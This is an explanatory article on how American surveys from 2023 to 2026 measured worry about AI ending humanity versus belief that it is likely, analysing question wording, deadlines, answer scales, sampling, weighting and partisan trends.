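# Worry that AI will end humanity and belief that it is likely: what American surveys show

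## What do pollsters ask about AI ending humanity?

Some American pollsters ask people how concerned they are that artificial intelligence (AI) might end humanity, and others ask how likely they think it is. The answers can be quite different. On 3 April 2023, 46% of American adults told YouGov (2023), a polling company, that they were concerned AI would end the human race. Eleven days later, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own survey. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used it to estimate that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within fifty years.

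Pollsters asked such questions before the current AI boom. In 2017, the polling firm Morning Consult asked Americans whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts maintained until January 2024. But most of the 45 surveys on the list are from 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems.

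YouGov asked a worry question, about how worried people are that AI could end humanity. Rethink Priorities asked a likelihood question, about how probable people think it is that AI will end humanity. People may answer a likelihood question in words or with a percentage. Rethink Priorities set a deadline of fifty years for the extinction to happen, but many likelihood questions have no deadline. The gap between the share of people worried about AI ending humanity and the share who call it likely was 24 percentage points in April 2023. Two questions remain: what explains the gap, and what we can infer from each figure about how alarmed the American public is.

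### The worry question

YouGov asked, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will cause ..." Respondents could answer very concerned, somewhat concerned, not very concerned, not at all concerned, or not sure. Three years later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens nearly the same question with the same five answers, so readers can compare the two surveys without worrying much about wording.

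Other pollsters have asked about outcomes less extreme than the end of the human race. In July 2023 YouGov asked voters how concerned they were about a "threat to the existence of the human race", according to AI Impacts. The poll was for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. Two months earlier Reuters and Ipsos had asked whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful as to put humankind's future at risk. Someone could be concerned about such a threat, or agree that the risk exists, and still expect humanity to survive.

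The choice of verb has a similar effect. People can agree that something "could" happen if they can't rule it out, but agreeing that it "will" happen means making a forecast. YouGov's wording falls somewhere between the two because it uses "will" after the phrase "the possibility that".

Elsey and Moss point out that people may have taken "concerned" in YouGov's question to mean how probable the outcome was, how concerning it would be if it happened, how anxious they felt about it, or some combination of these. They therefore asked about likelihood separately. They also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, with answers from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". Because that question covers all of AI's negative effects, it doesn't measure worry about extinction specifically.

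Earlier questions in a survey may also affect people's answers. In YouGov's 3 April poll, respondents answered questions about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and about the proposed pause before they reached the worry question. The pause question quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected to the order. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll that dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question later, and the share of respondents who were concerned was the same.

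### The likelihood question

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction within the next ten years and within the next fifty. They answered on a verbal scale that started at "not at all likely" and went up through "only slightly likely" and "moderately likely". In June, Rethink Priorities polled the public again, about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. This time it asked for a numerical probability "that the development of artificial intelligence will lead to the extinction of humanity by ...", according to AI Impacts' transcription.

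Deadlines matter for a reason that has nothing to do with psychology. If AI ends humanity within ten years, it has also ended humanity within fifty, and within any longer period one cares to name. So a person whose beliefs are consistent can never give a lower probability for the longer period than for the shorter one:

P(within 10 years) ≤ P(within 50 years) ≤ P(ever)

When a pollster names no deadline, respondents can consider even the very distant future. YouGov named none in its second poll of April 2023, and Elsey and Moss remark that respondents may have been thinking that far ahead. If a poll with no deadline and a poll about the next fifty years produce different figures, the difference does not show that the polls disagree.

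The same YouGov poll also differed in asking the worry question only of respondents who had not answered that it was "impossible" for AI to end the human race. YouGov did this to avoid forcing people to assume that AI could end humanity before they said how they felt about it.

Pollsters who want a numerical estimate can let respondents give their own number or have them choose from a list. In March 2023, the British polling company Public First offered six options when it asked about the risk that an advanced AI would drive humanity extinct in the next hundred years. Half of the options were 1% or lower. Respondents with no settled view might reasonably infer from such a list that very small numbers are normal answers.

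Pollsters also summarize numerical answers differently. They usually report answers on a verbal scale as a share, such as the share of people who chose "moderately likely" or more. They usually report percentages as a median, the value with half of the answers above it and half below. A median probability is not a share of the population, so analysts can't subtract it from the share who are worried. To calculate the gap between worry and belief from numerical answers, they first have to pick a threshold, such as 10% or 50%, and count the people at or above it.

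| Survey (2023) | What respondents judged | Deadline | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Risk that an advanced AI causes human extinction | 100 years | Six options, the third-lowest being 1% |
| YouGov, 3 April | Concern that AI will end the human race | None | Four degrees of concern, or "not sure" |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Likelihood that AI ends the human race | None | Degrees of likelihood, or "impossible" |
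| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction | 10 and 50 years | Verbal scale from "not at all likely" upwards |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Probability that AI leads to human extinction | The year 2100 | A percentage |

### From answers to a headline figure

YouGov's 46% combines, as is customary, the 19% who were very concerned and the 27% who were somewhat concerned in its 3 April poll of 20,810 adults. Another 23% were not very concerned, 17% not at all concerned and 13% not sure.

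The gap between worry and perceived likelihood depends heavily on which answers are counted. If only the very concerned are counted, the worry figure is 19%, which is three points below Rethink Priorities' likelihood figure of 22% instead of 24 points above it. The likelihood figure counts everyone who answered "moderately likely" or higher. It excludes those who answered "only slightly likely", although they also think there is some chance.

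Combined figures like this lose detail when people repeat them. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the 46% in YouGov's second poll as either "concerned" or "very concerned". YouGov's term for the milder answer was "somewhat concerned". Dropping "somewhat" makes the larger part of that group sound more concerned than they were.

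The "not sure" option also affects the total. If YouGov had excluded the roughly 14% of respondents who were unsure, the 46% would have become about 53%, a majority. Other pollsters record hardly any undecided people. In a January 2023 telephone survey, Monmouth University recorded 99% of respondents as either worried or not worried about AI as an existential threat. Some of them would presumably have chosen "not sure" if they had seen it on a YouGov screen.

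*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives a British example of how seeing only some of a survey's answers can mislead. In a survey by the Office for National Statistics, 43% of adults said that AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% said that the risks were greater, and 14% said that the benefits were greater. A reader who saw only the last two figures would see two pessimists for every optimist and miss the largest group.

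Some scales offer more answers that express concern than answers that don't. YouGov's own worry question has two of each. In the poll for the AI Policy Institute, the degrees of concern were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", so three of the four expressed some concern. A mildly uneasy person can easily choose "not very concerned" on YouGov's scale. On the other scale the nearest answer is "somewhat", and a pollster who adds up the top three answers will count that person as concerned.

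Published totals can differ slightly from the sum of the published shares because pollsters add the unrounded shares and round afterwards. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov reported that 14% of respondents were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, and gave the total as 41%.

### Who answers, and how pollsters adjust the sample

Both April 2023 figures come from online surveys. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a similar pool, and paid each person £0.75 for about five minutes. It advertised the task only as a survey about current attitudes, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI.

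The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a panel of this type for its AI surveys. Probability samples are expensive to do well. Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, notes that its panel for years supplied tablets and data plans to adults without internet at home. Of the 112 studies of opinion on AI whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, only 18% used probability samples, while 39% used online samples with some effort to make them representative and 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustment.

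The most common adjustment is weighting. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster counts each young man as more than one person and each member of an over-represented group as less than one. YouGov weighted its 2026 sample by gender, age, race, education, region and several measures of voting and party, using demographic targets from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent counted as about a twentieth of a person and another as about five people.

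Weighting increases the margin of error. By convention, the margin is set so that chance alone would move a result by no more than that amount in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of n, or 3.0 points for 1,099 people. Uneven weights make the result less stable because a few heavily weighted people can move it. The usual correction is to multiply the margin by the square root of 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of weights that average one. YouGov's s was 0.809, which raises the margin to 3.8 points, the figure YouGov published. The 1,099 respondents therefore give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 660 people.

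A margin of error covers only the error that comes from random sampling. Opt-in panels aren't randomly sampled, so the margin holds only if panel members have the same opinions as people outside the panel with the same age, education and voting record. A larger sample doesn't make that more likely. YouGov's 20,810 respondents reduced chance error to about one percentage point, but if people who join survey panels worry more or less about AI than similar people who don't join, the resulting error would be as large with 20,000 respondents as with 1,000.

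Rethink Priorities arrived at its 22% by multilevel regression with poststratification, a method which starts from the same problem and takes another route. The analyst first uses the survey to estimate opinion within each demographic group, and then adds the groups up according to their shares of the population. Suppose that 70% of a sample are graduates, that 30% of the graduates call extinction likely, and that 20% of the others do. The raw result is 27%. If graduates are only 35% of the population, the adjusted result is 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 20, or 23.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

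In practice the groups are much narrower than that. Elsey and Moss had 2,444 usable respondents and divided the population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, so many combinations contained one respondent or none. The regression estimates opinion in a group with few or no respondents partly from the answers of similar groups. This method gives a separate range of uncertainty for each estimate rather than a single margin of error for the survey.

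Statistical adjustment cannot correct for characteristics that are missing from the model. Elsey and Moss were concerned about people who are seldom online and about those who never are, who made up about 7% of American adults in 2021. As a check, they weighted the sample a second way that included frequency of internet use, and the estimates hardly changed. This helps with people who are seldom online but not with those who never are, and Elsey and Moss accept that no adjustment removes every bias from an opt-in sample.

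Chance error of a few points could not produce a 24-point gap. Differences between the two panels, or between the two methods of adjustment, might account for some of it. Determining how much would require surveys that asked the same people both questions.

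## What did the surveys that asked both questions find?

In April 2023 YouGov asked the same people both questions and found almost no gap between worry and belief. Of the 1,000 adult citizens in its second poll, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race and 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. YouGov's likelihood question had no deadline. When Rethink Priorities asked its own respondents that month about extinction by two deadlines, far fewer expected it. Comparing the two surveys partly shows how much of the gap comes from the deadline.

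### YouGov's second poll

YouGov redesigned the poll to answer criticism of the first one, so the new questionnaire began with extinction in general. YouGov asked respondents how likely humanity was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and then how concerned they were about it ending from any cause. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. YouGov drew the list from several sources, including an earlier poll in which people had named causes of extinction in their own words. Respondents rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and the 10% who answered "impossible" skipped the question about how concerned they were that it would.

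These changes barely affected the worry figures. Some 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, each within a point of the first poll's result. YouGov says that Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

The answers about likelihood had nearly the same pattern as those about worry. In the breakdown quoted by Elsey and Moss, 17% called extinction from AI very likely and 27% called it somewhat likely. The gap between worry and perceived likelihood is one point if only the strongest answers count, and two points if the milder ones count as well.

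The order of the questions probably did not raise the level of concern. People who have just called an outcome somewhat likely may feel bound to be somewhat concerned about it, but 46% were also concerned in the first poll, where respondents had not rated the likelihood of extinction. If the order contributed to the match, it probably did so by distorting the likelihood figure. Respondents had just been thinking about periods of up to a million years, and the question about AI named no period, so they may have had the distant future in mind.

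Two points could easily be chance. YouGov puts the margin of error at about 3 points for a single figure. The margin for a difference between two answers from the same people depends on how many of them answered the two questions differently. If b is the share who were concerned but didn't call extinction likely, c is the share who called it likely but weren't concerned, and n is the number of respondents, then

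margin = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

In this case, b − c is 0.02 and n is 1,000. If 20% of respondents were in the two mismatched groups, the margin of error would be 2.8 points. It would fall to 2 points only if about nine in ten respondents gave matching answers. Weighting would widen it.

Similar totals also don't show that the people who were worried were the same people who thought the outcome likely. Nobody in either group had called the outcome impossible, so both groups came from the remaining 90% of the sample. One group was 46% of the sample and the other was 44%, so the overlap could be anything from nobody (46 + 44 − 90 = 0) to the whole of the smaller group. A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each pair of answers, would show the overlap, but YouGov's article gives only the totals. It is hard to believe that the groups didn't overlap at all, and Rethink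 Priorities' data are evidence against it, since people who expected AI to cause extinction tended to worry more about AI.

### AI compared with eight other threats

Comparing the two-point gap with the gaps for the other eight causes shows whether it is typical. The table gives the share of adult citizens who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause and the share who called it at least somewhat likely. The likelihood figures for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid come from a radio station's summary, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023). Its other six figures match those in YouGov's article.

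| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned | Likely | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| World war | 66% | 67% | −1 |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% | −3 |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% | −1 |
| AI | 46% | 44% | +2 |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% | −20 |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% | −13 |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% | 0 |

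AI ranked fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood. It was the only cause on the list that more people worried about than considered likely. For seven of the others, more people considered the cause likely than worried about it, and for an alien invasion the two shares were equal. Across all the causes, the likelihood figure averaged 5 points higher than the concern figure.

The two-point gap between concern and perceived likelihood for AI may be due to chance, but the difference between AI and asteroids is too large to be. The share of the sample who called extinction by asteroid likely was six points higher than the share who said the same of AI, yet the share concerned about it was nine points lower. One possible explanation is that the question set no deadline. A large asteroid will probably hit the Earth eventually, and a person can believe that without worrying about it. 80,000 Hours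 cites an estimate by its adviser Toby Ord that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. Half the sample called it at least somewhat likely, so many respondents can't have been using "likely" as a risk analyst would.

The 20-point difference for an act of God is harder to interpret. 98 Rock listed this item as "Armageddon or an act of God", and 80,000 Hours was unsure whether respondents meant it literally. A believer who expects God to end the world might not be worried about it. Whatever the reason, a high likelihood figure doesn't always come with a high worry figure, so the questionnaire doesn't automatically produce a match as close as the one for AI.

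Most people were at least somewhat concerned about some of the nine causes but not others. One in ten were concerned about all nine, and 17% about none. People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were much more likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity (63%) than people who never used them (37%). Both groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the users weren't simply more anxious about everything. They may have been younger, however, and concern about AI differed greatly by age.

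### Naming a cause raises concern

Before the poll mentioned any particular cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

This result seems inconsistent, because anyone concerned that AI will end the human race has a reason to be concerned that the human race will end. YouGov describes it as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. YouGov concludes that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, even when the poll first screens out those who think that cause is impossible.

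The label fits only loosely, because concern isn't a probability and doesn't have to follow the same rules. Someone might find extinction too abstract to care about until a pollster mentions nuclear war. The three-point difference for AI could be chance, but the 23-point difference for nuclear weapons is too large for that, so YouGov's conclusion holds even though the AI result is weak evidence for it.

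Likelihood answers follow a similar pattern. Some 51% of respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within the next thousand years, but 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end it, with no deadline. Those figures are strictly consistent only if about a fifth of the public expects nuclear weapons to end humanity more than a thousand years from now. A more natural explanation is that people found it easier to make up their minds when the question named a familiar weapon. On the question about any cause, 19% weren't sure.

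This affects both AI figures, the 46% and the 44%. People gave these answers just after a pollster had suggested AI as a way for humanity to end, so neither figure measures how many would have thought of AI on their own.

### Does age divide worry more than belief?

Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov explains the age differences it found by saying that young people are both more inclined to believe that extinction of any kind is near and more concerned about it. It argues that age groups differ more in how concerned they are than in how likely they think extinction is.

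The figures behind this claim are about extinction from any cause. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about it, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. In the same survey, 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older group thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. The age gap is larger for concern than for likelihood in percentage points (33 against 17), as YouGov says, but not as a ratio. The younger group's share was 2.1 times the older group's for concern and 2.3 times for likelihood.

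Percentage points and ratios give different results because few people of any age expect extinction within ten years. A share that starts at 13% can more than double without gaining many points. Odds, the number of people who give an answer for each person who doesn't, are less sensitive to this, and they support YouGov's conclusion. The young adults' odds of being concerned were about 4.0 times the older group's, and their odds of calling extinction likely were about 2.9 times the older group's. Each age group is only part of a sample of 1,000, so none of these comparisons is precise.

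The comparison also pairs a worry question that has no deadline with a likelihood question that has a very short one. YouGov notes that the age differences in likelihood narrow over longer periods, which would strengthen its claim for those periods. But Elsey and Moss found that belief in extinction from AI also fell with age. Young people are therefore more worried about AI at least partly because more of them expect it to end humanity.

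### Rethink Priorities' survey

Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 survey partly to check YouGov's results. It estimated that 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within fifty years, and 9% thought so within ten years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely".

When the survey asked about daily worry over AI's negative effects, an estimated 72% of people worried only a little or not at all. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount, including fewer than 10% who worried a lot or more.

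Because that question covers every kind of harm, the share who worry about extinction every day should be no higher than 28% and is probably much lower. This is consistent with YouGov's 46%, since a person can be concerned about an outcome when a pollster brings it up and not think about it again for months. Rethink Priorities warns, however, that it had no comparable figures for other issues. Without them, nobody can tell whether 28% is low for this kind of issue.

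The survey also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI, the lowest share of the five named causes. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%).

The question allowed only one choice, so the result doesn't show that people dismiss AI risk. As a commenter on Rethink Priorities' online report pointed out, AI could be second on many people's lists and still get very few votes. In August 2025, when YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, 16% included robots or AI, which ranked fifth of eleven. The extra choices may not explain the whole increase, because two years of AI news had passed between the surveys.

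Party politics affects these rankings for reasons that have little to do with AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by an estimated 6% to 3% in Rethink Priorities' survey and by 18% to 12% in YouGov's later one. Democrats were much more likely to choose climate change, by 56% to 12% in the 2025 survey, so Republicans had more choices left for other causes.

### What respondents thought other people believed

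People may hide their real opinion about whether AI will cause extinction because they fear seeming unhinged if they expect it or naive if they don't. Rethink Priorities tried to avoid this problem by asking respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. Someone who is embarrassed by a belief may still be honest about how common they think it is.

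Respondents chose from ranges, and the most popular was 0–10% of the population. An estimated 64% of people expected the true share to be 20% or lower. To estimate the average and median guess from the ranges, the analysts fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The average was 18% and the median was 13%. The average is higher because a minority guessed very high numbers.

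Both figures are above the 9% who held the belief themselves, so some people may have understated their own expectation of extinction out of embarrassment. They may also have overestimated how alarmed everyone else was, or struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question. Rethink Priorities says that its data can't separate these explanations. Even if the median guess were exactly right, the ten-year figure would rise only from 9% to 13%, still far below 44%.

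### What goes with daily worry

Elsey and Moss also examined which beliefs were associated with daily worry. They used multiple regression, which estimates how one answer varies with another while holding the other variables constant. The model included people's expectations of extinction within fifty years, of AI becoming more intelligent than humans, and of AI doing more good or more harm overall. It also controlled for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party.

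Worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and less strongly still with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find it easier to picture losing a job than human extinction, and that they may dwell more on job loss because they feel they can do something about it. They also acknowledge another possible explanation: the question about good and harm covers every way AI could turn out badly, including extinction.

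The question about daily worry adds to that problem because it is just as broad, and answers to one broad question tend to predict answers to another better than answers to a narrow question do. The model is therefore good evidence that people who expect extinction worry more, but weak evidence that extinction matters less to them than other harms. To test the second claim, a pollster would have to ask about daily worry over extinction specifically.

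An estimated 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected it to do more harm than good.

### How much of the gap does the deadline explain?

The main figures from April 2023, from highest to lowest, are 46%, 44%, 22% and 9%. Each step changes something different, so the sequence does not necessarily show alarm falling steadily as the question becomes more precise.

| Step | Fall in points | What changes |
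|---|---|---|
| 46% to 44% | 2 | Concern becomes likelihood |
| 44% to 22% | 22 | No deadline becomes fifty years, and the answer scale, sample, pollster and earlier questions change too |
| 22% to 9% | 13 | Fifty years becomes ten |

Only the fall from 22% to 9% isolates the effect of the deadline, because the same people answered on the same scale in the same survey. Seeing both periods may have encouraged them to give different answers, so the effect could be somewhat smaller among people who saw only one. This 13-point fall makes up about 35% of the total 37-point fall from 46% to 9%. Changing the question from concern to likelihood accounts for another 5% of the total fall.

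That leaves 22 points, or about 59%, in the step between the two surveys. This step makes up almost all of the 24-point gap between YouGov's worry figure and the fifty-year likelihood figure. The deadline could account for all of the step, and a rough calculation shows that this is plausible. In YouGov's poll, the share who thought extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely rose from 18% for the next ten years to 51% for the next thousand, which is 16 or 17 points for each tenfold increase in the period. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the rise from ten years to fifty is equivalent to about 19 points for a tenfold increase. At these rates, the fifty-year figure of 22% would reach 44% somewhere between 750 and 1,100 years. A respondent who hears no deadline could easily be thinking that far ahead.

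But the other differences between the surveys could also explain the whole gap. YouGov's 44% includes everyone who answered "somewhat likely", while Rethink Priorities' 22% leaves out everyone who answered "only slightly likely". Someone who thinks there is a small but real chance of extinction could give both answers without changing their mind.

The other questions in a survey also affect how people answer. In the April 2023 poll, which asked only about ways humanity could end, 53% called extinction from climate change at least somewhat likely. A later survey, YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*, reports that only a quarter thought so. That survey also asked about less extreme results of climate change, such as the loss of cities to rising seas, which 56% thought likely. Opinion may have changed between the two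 surveys, and the answer options may have differed. Still, the drop of about 28 points is larger than the one to be explained for AI, and it occurred between two YouGov surveys when no deadline was added to the question.

Results can differ just as much between pollsters who word their questions differently. In early 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and a few months later Elsey and Moss put the figure at 48%. Elsey and Moss offered more answers on either side of the neutral one, and Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. Support for pausing AI development differed much less between the two April surveys, at 58–61% in YouGov's and 51% in Rethink Priorities'.

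The deadline could therefore account for anything from none to all of the 22-point difference. Its effect could even be larger than 22 points, if Rethink Priorities' sample was otherwise more inclined than YouGov's to expect extinction.

One result avoids the problem of comparing two surveys, although it concerns extinction from any cause. In YouGov's second poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Compared with the 18% who thought it likely within ten years, that is a gap of 25 points. Compared with the 51% who thought it likely within a thousand years, the gap is minus 8. The people and the answers on concern are the same in both comparisons, so a pollster can create a wide gap or reverse it just by choosing the deadline. (98 Rock, incidentally, reported the 18% as people who "think we'll be gone" within ten years, though they had only called it at least somewhat likely.)

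A pollster could measure how a deadline affects answers about AI by asking everyone the worry question, then randomly assigning them a likelihood question with no deadline, a fifty-year deadline or a ten-year deadline, all with the same answer scale. No later American survey appears to have done this, or even to have asked the same people both of the questions in YouGov's second poll. YouGov repeated the worry question in spring 2026, but the likelihood questions it published from that survey were about AI becoming conscious or more intelligent than people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) comes closest to a cross-tabulation, but it compares belief in extinction with the issues voters considered most important rather than with how worried they were.

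## Where do the two figures stand in 2026?

In spring 2026, 45% of American adult citizens told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as in April 2023. In September, 63% of adults told the pollster Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. By these two figures, more people see a danger than worry about it. In other pairs of recent figures, worry is much more common than belief in the danger. The pairs differ because the pollsters asked about different outcomes and offered different answer choices.

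The 45% comes from YouGov's *AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of the poll Public First ran for the news organisation Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher worry figure, 73%. YouGov also polled Americans for two news organisations, in Yahoo/YouGov (2025) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick the most likely causes of extinction.

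Quotation marks in the table show wording from a pollster's own questionnaire or release. The other entries paraphrase published accounts, none of which mentions a deadline.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | None | 45% concerned, including 18% very concerned |
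| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | None | 73% concerned, including 38% very concerned |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | None | Most worried |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity someday | None | 53% expected it, according to press reports |
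| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | None | 63% at least a moderate risk, including 17% almost certain |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | None | 16% included AI |

### YouGov's worry question since 2023

YouGov has repeated its worry question several times since April 2023, so its results can show whether opinion has changed.

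| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| March 2024 | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The 10-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024, when the trade publication MarketingProfs reported the 36%, is too large to be chance. The margin of error for a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The first survey of April 2023 had a margin of about 1 point and the later ones had margins of about 4 points, so the margin for the fall is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 points. The recovery from 36% to 45% also exceeds its margin of about 5.5 points.

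The smaller changes are less certain. YouGov (2025) reported an increase from March to June 2025, but the 6-point difference is barely more than chance could produce between two samples of that size. The last change, from 43% to 45%, could easily be due to chance.

The share of Americans who expect AI to affect society negatively moved in a similar way in YouGov's surveys. It was 42% in March 2024, 34% that December, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025 and 46% in spring 2026. Concern about extinction was lowest when this share was lowest, and both had recovered by the summer of 2025. People may answer the worry question partly from their overall feeling about AI, which would fit the 2023 finding that daily worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good.

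Pew's surveys show no such dip. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew published one figure a year, so it could have missed a brief dip. The dip could also be specific to YouGov's panel.

Uncertainty about extinction has grown since 2023. In spring 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", up from 13% in the first poll of April 2023. Excluding "not sure" answers, about 54% were concerned in 2026, compared with 53% in April 2023 and 47% in March 2024.

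The extra uncertainty may come from the questionnaire. In the first poll of April 2023, YouGov asked the worry question third and last. In 2026, it was the last of 30 published questions, and YouGov asked the same respondents another 55 that it did not publish. Some people may have stopped thinking hard by then. They had also just answered questions about AI becoming conscious and about whether they trusted AI or military leaders more with decisions about deadly force. Fatigue or these earlier questions could have affected the result, so an exact return to the 2023 level would be partly luck even if opinion had not changed.

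Each respondent to the 2026 survey also rated ten other possible results of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15. More people were concerned about each of the 15 than about extinction. The share who were at least somewhat concerned ranged from 65%, for AI reinforcing society's biases, to 81%, for both deepfakes and the loss of privacy. The difference was larger among those who were very concerned. At least 37% were very concerned about each of the 15, about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

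More people were concerned about extinction than about the much nearer threat of AI to their own work. Among employed respondents, 36% were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay.

### Liberals now worry more than conservatives

Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, going from 45% to 44%.

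A 19-point change is hard to attribute to chance, even in a small group. If a survey of YouGov's usual size includes about 300 liberals, the margin of error for them is about 7 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 10 points.

These two figures allow only a rough estimate of the national one, which also depends on moderates and on people who choose no label. If liberals are a quarter of adult citizens and everyone else was as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023, the rise among liberals would bring the national figure from 46% in April 2023 to about 51%. The true figure could be several points higher or lower if moderates changed their minds too.

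Pew found a similar shift with a much broader question. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so Pew's national figure was 52% in both years.

Other polls show the same division by party:

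- In early 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.
- In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast in an Associated Press-NORC poll, the subject of Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

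Republicans may be following President Trump, who has played down the danger and opposed slowing AI development. But his remarks in September 2026 can't be the main cause, because the share of Republicans in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited had already fallen from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, and has since fallen by only one more point.

### Why 73% is not a rise from 45%

YouGov's figure for worry was 45% in spring, and Quinnipiac's was 73% in September. The two polls differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of this 28-point difference over six months, if any, reflects a change of opinion. The largest change in YouGov's own series is 10 points, over 20 months.

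YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to human survival. As with similarly worded questions in 2023, people can be concerned about such a threat and still expect humanity to survive it.

Quinnipiac's figure looks closer to the usual level of concern about AI's harms than to YouGov's figure for extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 72% were concerned about AI creating harmful weapons. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of adults were concerned about AI in general, 38% very and 42% somewhat (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share who were very concerned about human survival in September was also 38%. Many respondents may therefore have answered the survival question much as they would have answered one about AI in general.

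Quinnipiac also recorded far fewer undecided people, about 2% compared with 18% in YouGov's survey. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% were worried in Quinnipiac's survey and 54% in YouGov's. That narrows the gap from 28 points to 20, so undecided respondents could account for about 8 points of the original gap.

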